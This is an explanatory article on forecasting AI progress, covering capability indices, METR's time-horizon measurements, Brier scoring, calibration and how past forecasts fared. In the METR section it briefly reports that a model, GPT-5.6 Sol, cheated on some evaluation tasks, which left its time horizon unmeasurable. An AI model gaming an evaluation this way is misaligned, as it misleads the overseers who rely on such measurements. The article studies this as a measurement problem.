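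A common scale allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores show how much harder the hard benchmark is, which is enough to place the other two models on the scale.

The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. A year of progress at that rate would raise a score from 10% to 16% on a benchmark with an *α* of 1, and from 10% to 50% on one with an *α* of 4. A benchmark has a high *α* when its tasks are all about equally hard, so the same progress can saturate such a benchmark while barely raising scores on one whose tasks vary more in difficulty.

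Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning and has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch AI had earlier dated the change to April 2024 and put the rates at about 8 and 15 points a year, so the exact date and size of the speed-up are less certain than the speed-up itself.

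Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. The error becomes large over a longer period. Extending Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning to November 2026 gives about 146 points, which is below GPT-5's score in August 2025, but the best new model scored 174. Forecasters who extended the older trend missed a change in how developers trained models, which they would not have found by fitting a curve to earlier scores.

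The newer trend did better. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI projected 168 points for 12 November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, at the top of the interval and about five months earlier than the trend projected for that score. Some of the gap could come from changes to the index. According to Globaia, a website that plots the index, Epoch AI refits all of it when adding models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points.

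Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later data. On the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, a pair of straight lines did best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well but would give very different forecasts a few years out. On a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. The speed-up may be mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and developers can train models on the results.

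A single number also hides differences between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 overall but 167 in software. A company choosing a coding model by the overall index could have picked the wrong one. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models at the top of the index on Epoch AI's own work, and neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

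### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizon is in minutes and hours, so it has no maximum score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the measurement works. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and security, and takes an average of the successful times as each task's length. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve on which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

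chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the task's length, *β* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the time horizon, the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve also gives the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that this length was about five times shorter than the time horizon, which makes *β* about 0.86. A model with a two-hour time horizon would then have an 80% chance on a 24-minute task. If the curve held that far, the chance would be 90% on a nine-minute task and 99% on one of about 35 seconds. METR does not publish 99% figures because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

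The time horizon is an average over tasks, and an agent may always fail on some of them. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Forecasters project the time horizon by assuming that it keeps doubling at a fixed interval. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025, while some estimates for the period since 2024 are closer to four months. Growing from GPT-5's level in August 2025, the time horizon would reach about 10 hours in November 2026 with a seven-month doubling time, or about 31 hours with a four-month doubling time.

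METR's measurements can't easily show which is right, because METR has too few long tasks. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", the newsletter Understanding AI reported. At one doubling every four months, that range spans about 15 months of progress. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long.

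The next measurement was harder still because, Metavert reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

Critics had already objected that the result depended on too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public, so a developer could train for them even by accident. In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the old error bars, which is reassuring about the method, although the bars were wide.

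The growth rate is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because it affects old and new models equally, but at a four-month doubling time it would shift the forecast date for agents completing a week-long task by almost five months.

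Some doublings of the time horizon may be easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human completion time. Among tasks that take people two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast doubling could partly reflect models passing through this easier range.

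The time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at similar rates. The time horizon for self-driving cars grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Forecasters therefore can't use a projection from software tasks to date progress in other work unless someone has measured a starting time horizon for that work.

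By November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), had reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Asking language models to predict scores

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Park, Mendes and colleagues asked a language model to predict benchmark scores directly. They collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, gave GPT-5 a description of each test without its name or any results, and asked for the score. GPT-5 was off by almost 15 points on average, compared with 21 to 23 points for guessing the average score every time. On a small subset, GPT-5 did better than seven doctoral students in the field, who were off by about 20 points.

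GPT-5's error was almost the same for papers published after its training data ended (14.8 points against 14.7), so its predictions probably weren't just memorized results. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder, which could help a researcher decide what to build. But an error of 15 points is too large for tracking progress. The task also did not involve predicting a future model's scores, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o are older than GPT-5.

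In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 an AI system's name, some public facts about it and a few sample questions from a benchmark, then asked what share of the benchmark's questions the system would get right. On each of seven benchmarks, these estimates explained between 50% and 89% of the differences between systems' scores. When given two systems, Claude and two other language models picked the higher scorer 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 64% for always picking the newer system.

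Most of this ability came from recognizing the systems by name. In another comparison, Claude ranked 81.7% of pairs correctly from the name and sample questions, and 82.0% when it also had the provider, release date and settings. Without the name, provider and date, its estimates were only slightly better than giving every system the same score.

The advantage nearly disappeared on eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended. Without sample questions, Claude ranked 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than release dates did (90% interval −1 to +6). This result is uncertain, and Shan and colleagues ran the check after their main analysis, but it matters because forecasters most need help with new benchmarks. For systems released after the cutoff, the best guide was their published scores on other benchmarks, which ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

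## How predictions are made checkable and graded

A projected benchmark score is fairly easy to check, because someone will measure the actual score. Many predictions about AI are vaguer, such as Elon Musk's 2024 statement that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Jessica Taylor graded this "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, the latest of a yearly series, but noted that AI's uneven abilities made the prediction hard to evaluate.

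A checkable prediction specifies an event, a date, a probability, and the source that will be used to decide whether the event happened. A forecaster who gives no date can always reply that the event is still coming, and one who says that something "could" happen, without giving a probability, can't be wrong.

When a predicted event is vague, forecasters can grade the prediction by what a named person says about it. One question in a 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Taylor also records a $1,000 bet on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030. The mathematician Daniel Litt will judge the bet, so both sides will know the result, though his opinion could be eccentric.

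Forecasts about the distant future take longer to grade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, so that researchers can learn which kinds of forecaster do best before relying on anyone's longer-range forecasts.

### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

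The 169 people in the 2022 tournament were either experts in the subjects of the questions or superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on earlier questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025, so the superforecasters' prediction scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95.

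| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Coin flip, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both groups scored much worse on this question than a 50% forecast would have, but answering 50% to every question about an unlikely event isn't sensible. If events given a 2.3% forecast happen 2.3% of the time, the forecaster's average score on them is about 0.02. The experts' forecast had a better expected score than the other group's if the true chance was above about 5.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

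Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier scores, where lower is better, by overstating or understating their confidence. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by forecasting 70%. Forecasting 100% gives an expected score of 0.30, and forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

Forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who picks such questions will get an excellent average score even if they know nothing about AI.

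### Calibration and narrow intervals

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can still differ in accuracy. Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another says 90% for 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the rest, of which five happen. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) prompted language models to match the true frequencies and to assign higher probabilities to the events that occur.

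People can predict a quantity, such as a benchmark score, by giving an interval. If they give many 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the true value. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) collected readers' 90% intervals for questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. It was too early to grade the answers, so Carlini examined how they were distributed. Comparing people's intervals can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the true values. If half of a group answers 10 to 20 and the other half answers 30 to 40, at least half of the intervals must miss the true value.

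Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley who commissioned forecasts of several benchmarks, thinks most beginners underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be. A forecaster can have the right middle estimate and still be badly overconfident about surprises. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares his 2022 forecast for the MATH benchmark with that of the AI experts in the tournament. Their middle estimates for 2024 were almost identical, at 80.7% and 80%, but he put a 5% chance on a score above 97.5%, while the experts put the same chance on a score above 95%.

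AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for the end of 2025. Some gave 80% intervals, which are ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 87% of the intervals for SWE-bench Verified contained the final score, but only 57.7% of those for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did. The average across all seven questions with intervals was about 77%, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

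The revenue figure is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because all 111 intervals were for the same outcome. In a single exceptional year for sales, that outcome would fall outside most of them.

### Disputed resolutions

Even a question with a number, a date and a named benchmark can be hard to resolve. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, did not count this score because they understood it to reflect the best of five attempts at each task. They accepted only single attempts, since a programmer fixing a real bug can't use hidden tests to choose the best of five repairs.

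On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems also in the survey, they accepted the best of 128 attempts, which the rules allowed because the run cost less than paying people to do the work. Both decisions are defensible, but a forecaster who had read only the benchmarks' names couldn't have guessed them. The o3 decision didn't affect the outcome, because the best score had reached 80.9% by December 2025, but it would have decided a question about whether any model would pass 71% by April.

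The dispute over the MATH benchmark was about whether models could use calculators. Steinhardt had resolved his question for the end of June 2023 at 69.6%. In August, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%. A reader asked whether the new result would count, since nothing in the text of Steinhardt's question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, seemed to exclude it. Someone who had helped collect the benchmark's human scores replied that calculators were against the rules. The rule was in a comment from early 2022 under a different Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

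The argument for banning code is that many contest problems become easy if a program can try a thousand possible answers, and the people who took the test had no calculators. That is a good reason if the question is about mathematical reasoning, but a forecast of what customers will be able to do should probably allow code, since customers can use it too. Forecasters needed to know which of these questions they were answering before they gave a number.

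A forecast can also become impossible to grade if the source meant to settle it disappears. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would rate a model's persuasion ability as "High" or above by the end of 2025. The rating came from the company's Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous abilities. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, which left no rating to check the forecasts against.

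The same revision changed how OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May, Binksmith and his colleagues expected to declare the question about those risks ambiguous too, but Epoch AI's final results listed it as a "Yes". Someone who had given the median forecast of 30% therefore received a score of 0.49 on a question that would otherwise not have counted.

Forecasters can also misread questions or start from outdated figures. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, predicted revenue of about $17 billion for the three companies. That was very close to their total for 2025, but the question was about annualized revenue, meaning December's revenue times 12, which came to about $30.5 billion. Cotra at first blamed her error on misreading the question, then realised that she had multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was already annualized,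 by her guess at growth. That starting figure was out of date. The survey had implied about $4.5 billion, but a friend of Cotra's put the true figure at $6.4 billion.

In January 2026 Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would, by the end of the year, write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics journal or theoretical computer science conference could publish. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the papers. Cotra called the forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit" in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The squared error of her forecast is 0.64 if the answer is yes and 0.04 if it is no.

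### Why public tallies disagree

People who grade long lists of predictions make a judgement like this for almost every prediction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. An article repeating the claim counted 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, checked the list the article cited and got 7%. Kurzweil's figure is still 78% without the 12 late predictions, so nearly all of the disagreement is about whether the other predictions came true.

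The State of AI Report, an annual review published by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, Air Street Capital, ends with about ten predictions for the next year. The report grades its own predictions and lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 made from 2018 to 2025. A partial was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event. The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit and 67% if they count as hits. For the 2025 predictions alone, with two hits and five partials out of ten, it ranges from 20% to 70%.

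An investor who grades his own forecasts has a reason to be generous, but these forecasters explain every verdict and leave the original wording unchanged, so readers can regrade the predictions. They might want to regrade the prediction that Nvidia's challengers would make no "meaningful dent" in its position, which the forecasters scored as correct without defining the phrase. The forecasters' accuracy was lowest on investment and geopolitics, at 38% each when partly correct predictions count as half, though each category had only four predictions. The predictions can't be given a Brier score because they have no probabilities.

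Tallies also differ because they cover different forecasters. Taylor found that the predictions about 2025 in her collection mostly overestimated progress. Of the 12 she graded, one was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false or probably false. Her own prediction was among the ten, but it had underestimated progress. She warned, however, that people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

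This kind of selection can produce a misleading record even if people are right on average. Suppose a benchmark score turns out to be 60%, and people's private forecasts were spread evenly from 40% to 80%. If only those who expected more than 70% posted their forecasts, every public prediction would be too high, even though the average forecast was exactly right.

A tournament with a fixed list of questions avoids part of this problem, because cautious participants have to answer too. In the 2022 tournament, both groups underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks. This result doesn't contradict Taylor's finding, since the people, questions and years were all different. Steinhardt suspected that selection had also made the experts look more accurate, because those who choose to register a forecast may be better informed.

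### Credit for difficulty

Writers famous for a correct prediction are a poor sample of all writers who made predictions. Holden Karnofsky explained on his blog Cold Takes that this was why he asked the consultancy Arb Research to study Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three had made many predictions about technology and were not known mainly for being right.

Arb graded each prediction twice. Correctness runs from 0 (clearly wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (clearly right). Difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

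- 1: people already generally knew it.
- 2: experts agreed on it.
- 3: it was speculative but on trend.
- 4: it was above the trend or oddly detailed.
- 5: there was no trend to go on.

Multiplying the two gives a score from 0 to 10. A correct statement of common knowledge scores 2, and a correct prediction of something unprecedented scores 10. The scale stops people from building a good record out of safe predictions, but it does little to discourage wild ones. Someone who makes five predictions of the hardest kind and gets one right averages 2, the same as someone who states only common knowledge.

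*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) applied the scale to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Of 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024, the grader marked 19 totally correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous and seven totally wrong. (The post undercounts each of the last two categories by one.) The average score was 3.37, compared with 2.50 for Asimov. The grader acknowledges that this comparison is unfair to Asimov, whose predictions were made 36 years ahead on average.

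The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. A prediction's difficulty is particularly hard to judge afterwards, because a development that has happened tends to look as if it was on trend. The result still makes Kokotajlo's scenario impressive, because a stricter grader would have to overturn many of the 19 to make it look ordinary.

### Questions that share a cause

Five correct forecasts about five benchmarks provide less evidence than five independent forecasts would. A model that is better at programming is usually better at mathematics too, and Epoch AI suggests that a single underlying ability may explain why scores on the survey's five benchmarks rise together. AI Digest found that the forecasts were also mostly correlated, so a respondent who expected fast progress on one question usually expected it on the others.

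If *n* questions all have the same correlation *r* with each other, they carry about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With five questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2. A forecaster who got all five right may have made one good guess about the pace of progress.

Allowing for correlation between results also makes a bad record look less bad. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for four AI results in the 2022 tournament, including the olympiad, gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. That would count heavily against the superforecasters if the results were independent. If the same advance in language models produced all four, their answers are consistent with a chance as high as 2.3%, and although they were still wrong, they may have made only one mistake.

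### Right, but late

In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast has a squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.0001 for a forecast of 1%. OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, just over eight months after the deadline, using a newer model. Someone who had expected the first such proof in the 2040s would have been right about 2025 but would have been a much worse guide than McLau to what happened in 2026.

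The prediction was false, and anyone who had spent money relying on it would have lost out. But it was also a better estimate of the pace of progress than many forecasts that scored well, and the record should include both facts. The State of AI Report has similar misses, including a 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. The report describes its misses as more about timing than direction, but still counts them as misses.

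When forecasters predict scores for several dates, a grader can see whether they were wrong about the level or only about the timing. Steinhardt's forecasters did this for benchmark scores at the end of June in each of four years. From her ten yes-or-no forecasts, Cotra estimated in August 2026 that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She added that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so the estimate may not carry over to messier work.

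A missed date is evidence about pace only if the event eventually happens. Luu describes how Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Fifteen years later, in 2016, he was predicting it for 2029, about 18 years after the original date.

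## Formal forecasts since 2021 compared with results

Most of the organised forecasts that have come due since 2021 underestimated AI benchmark scores. Several of the largest errors each resulted from a single new model that appeared within weeks of the forecast or just before the deadline. Forecasters also overestimated some things, such as how much the public would worry about AI.

### Steinhardt's contest

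In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered prizes for forecasting the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

When the record on MATH, a set of high-school contest problems, was 6.9%, the forecasters predicted that it would reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, they predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. They had considered scores this high very unlikely, so their forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. They did better on the other two benchmarks, which test vision. Scores rose somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in short videos, and somewhat slower on classifying photographs altered to fool the program.

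The 12.7% forecast for MATH was too low only because Google published its Minerva result on the day the question closed. Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the result had come out a day later, the forecast would have been too high. The forecasters had also predicted a score of just over 50% for June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly optimistic at the time, but Minerva reached roughly that score three years earlier.

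Some of the overconfidence may have come from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and its members gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% in 2026. Specialists may have been no better. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

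In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and they were much better. The MATH record of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU fell at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, the forecasting website, gave similar distributions and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their July 2022 median forecast of 72.5% for MMLU was again far off. Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

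He had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH happened, but he had forgotten that the next models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from bigger models. These results are encouraging, but two forecasts are too few to establish much skill.

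### The 2022 tournament

Experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers.

Four of those answers concerned AI abilities. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups gave their highest probability to the result on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages (20.1% from superforecasters and 43.5% from experts), and their lowest to the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave the MMLU result 7.2%, less than the 9.3% they gave the MATH result.

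Their first answers about MATH had been much worse. They gave a 95% chance that the 2024 record would be below 55%, at about the time Minerva reached 50.3%. They raised the forecast in the tournament's final stage, after seeing that result. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress, but the group's final forecast was still too low.

The experts may have forecast AI better because they understood it better, or because people tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which helps only when the field does progress fast. The experts' forecasts about climate technology suggest the second explanation. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air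 by a factor of 60, compared with 32 for the superforecasters.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters beat neither a rule that extended the current trend nor one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

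That supports extending trends in AI less than it appears to, because many of the questions were suited to simple forecasting rules. A forecast of no change on MATH would have been badly wrong.

The forecasters who were most accurate on the tournament's early questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than the least accurate. Accuracy on those questions therefore did not show whose views of long-term dangers to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would.

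### An older set of questions without an overall bias

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI research, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Open Philanthropy (2023) graded the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 and found that forecasters had no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress.

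This average combined errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, as they did in the later exercises, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, although that could be due to chance.

One interpretation is that AI kept doing surprisingly well on tests while its wider effects lagged behind. The analyst who graded the questions considered this interpretation and gave good reasons to doubt it. One of the computing measures covered the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers over six months depends heavily on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to the period since.

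The forecasts were also not very accurate. Metaculus compares the probability a forecast put near the true value with the probability an even spread over the permitted range would have put there. An even spread scores zero. These forecasts averaged 0.70, while the average for numerical questions across the site was 2.17. About 30% did no better than an even spread, despite prize money. A smaller group of top forecasters and AI safety researchers averaged 1.77 on an earlier set of 11 numerical questions, but those questions may have been easier.

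### Forecasts for 2025, before and after o3

The 421 people in the AI Digest survey answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They seemed especially likely to overestimate progress.

The median forecasts were close to the results on several benchmarks. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning problems where the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. The median forecast for it was 1.1 and the best result was 1.13, though Google's Gemini 3 Pro got that score on only five of the seven problems. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

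The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, when the previous record was 2%. Binksmith and colleagues pointed out that this already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Forecasts made before the announcement turned out about 30 points too low, and those made after it about 10 points too high. These opposite errors partly explain why the overall median was nearly perfect.

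Forecasters on Metaculus overreacted more. In early 2025, their median forecast for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, and even the lower quartile was 52%. The median fell to 42.4% by the last estimate. The 24% score for o3 was OpenAI's own figure, while Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, never got o3 above 18.7%.

The survey's respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports, with a median forecast of 88% against a result of 80.9%. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty tasks were holding scores down, because earlier estimates put them at 5% to 10% of the total and models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks. However, OpenAI's later audit implied that a model without inside knowledge might not be able to exceed 83.6%, so the respondents may have misjudged the test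 rather than the models.

Respondents were too low on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from computer-security competitions. The median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these could suggest that a model was dangerous. Respondents were also too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. But OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the forecast and the result were for rather different tests.

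Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's risk rating for cybersecurity would rise and a 65% chance that its rating for models' ability to act without supervision would, and both rose. Their 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was too low. OpenAI could raise that rating if a model helped experts invent a new kind of threat or if it gave enough help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, but respondents had underestimated how likely the second was. OpenAI rates its own models, so the forecasts were partly about what it would be willing to announce.

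The largest error was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. A lag between progress on benchmarks and AI's effects outside the laboratory could explain why public concern was lower than forecast, but not why revenue was higher.

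Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, even though her revenue forecast was also far too low. Her benchmark forecasts were all too high except the one for FrontierMath, which she made a week before the o3 announcement. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The experts, superforecasters and members of the public all answer a monthly survey. The experts disagree widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest comes from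 each expert's own uncertainty.

In 2025 the median expert predicted a top score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the top score had reached 94% by September 2026.

Epoch AI released a corrected version of the test in June 2026, after the experts had made their forecast. A third of the original problems had been flagged as fatally flawed. If no model could get credit for those, the highest possible score on the old version was about 67%, so the experts' forecast of 75% may have been unreachable on it. The forecast was still much too low for the corrected version.

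In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

One reader objected that this exaggerated the advance. GPT-5.2 had solved five of the set's 15 hard problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but between them they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 may have added only two that no earlier model could solve. The objection is fair because the test is very small, and the standard error of a 33% score on 15 problems is about 12 percentage points. Still, the experts had in effect predicted that models would solve two of the problems in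 2026 and five in 2030.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest until then was an hour and a half. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR announced that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already close to the year-end forecasts.

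The superforecasters nevertheless expected faster progress than the experts on this measure. Their median date for an 80% chance of success on eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. These forecasts have not yet been resolved.

Revenue was ahead of the forecasts again. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

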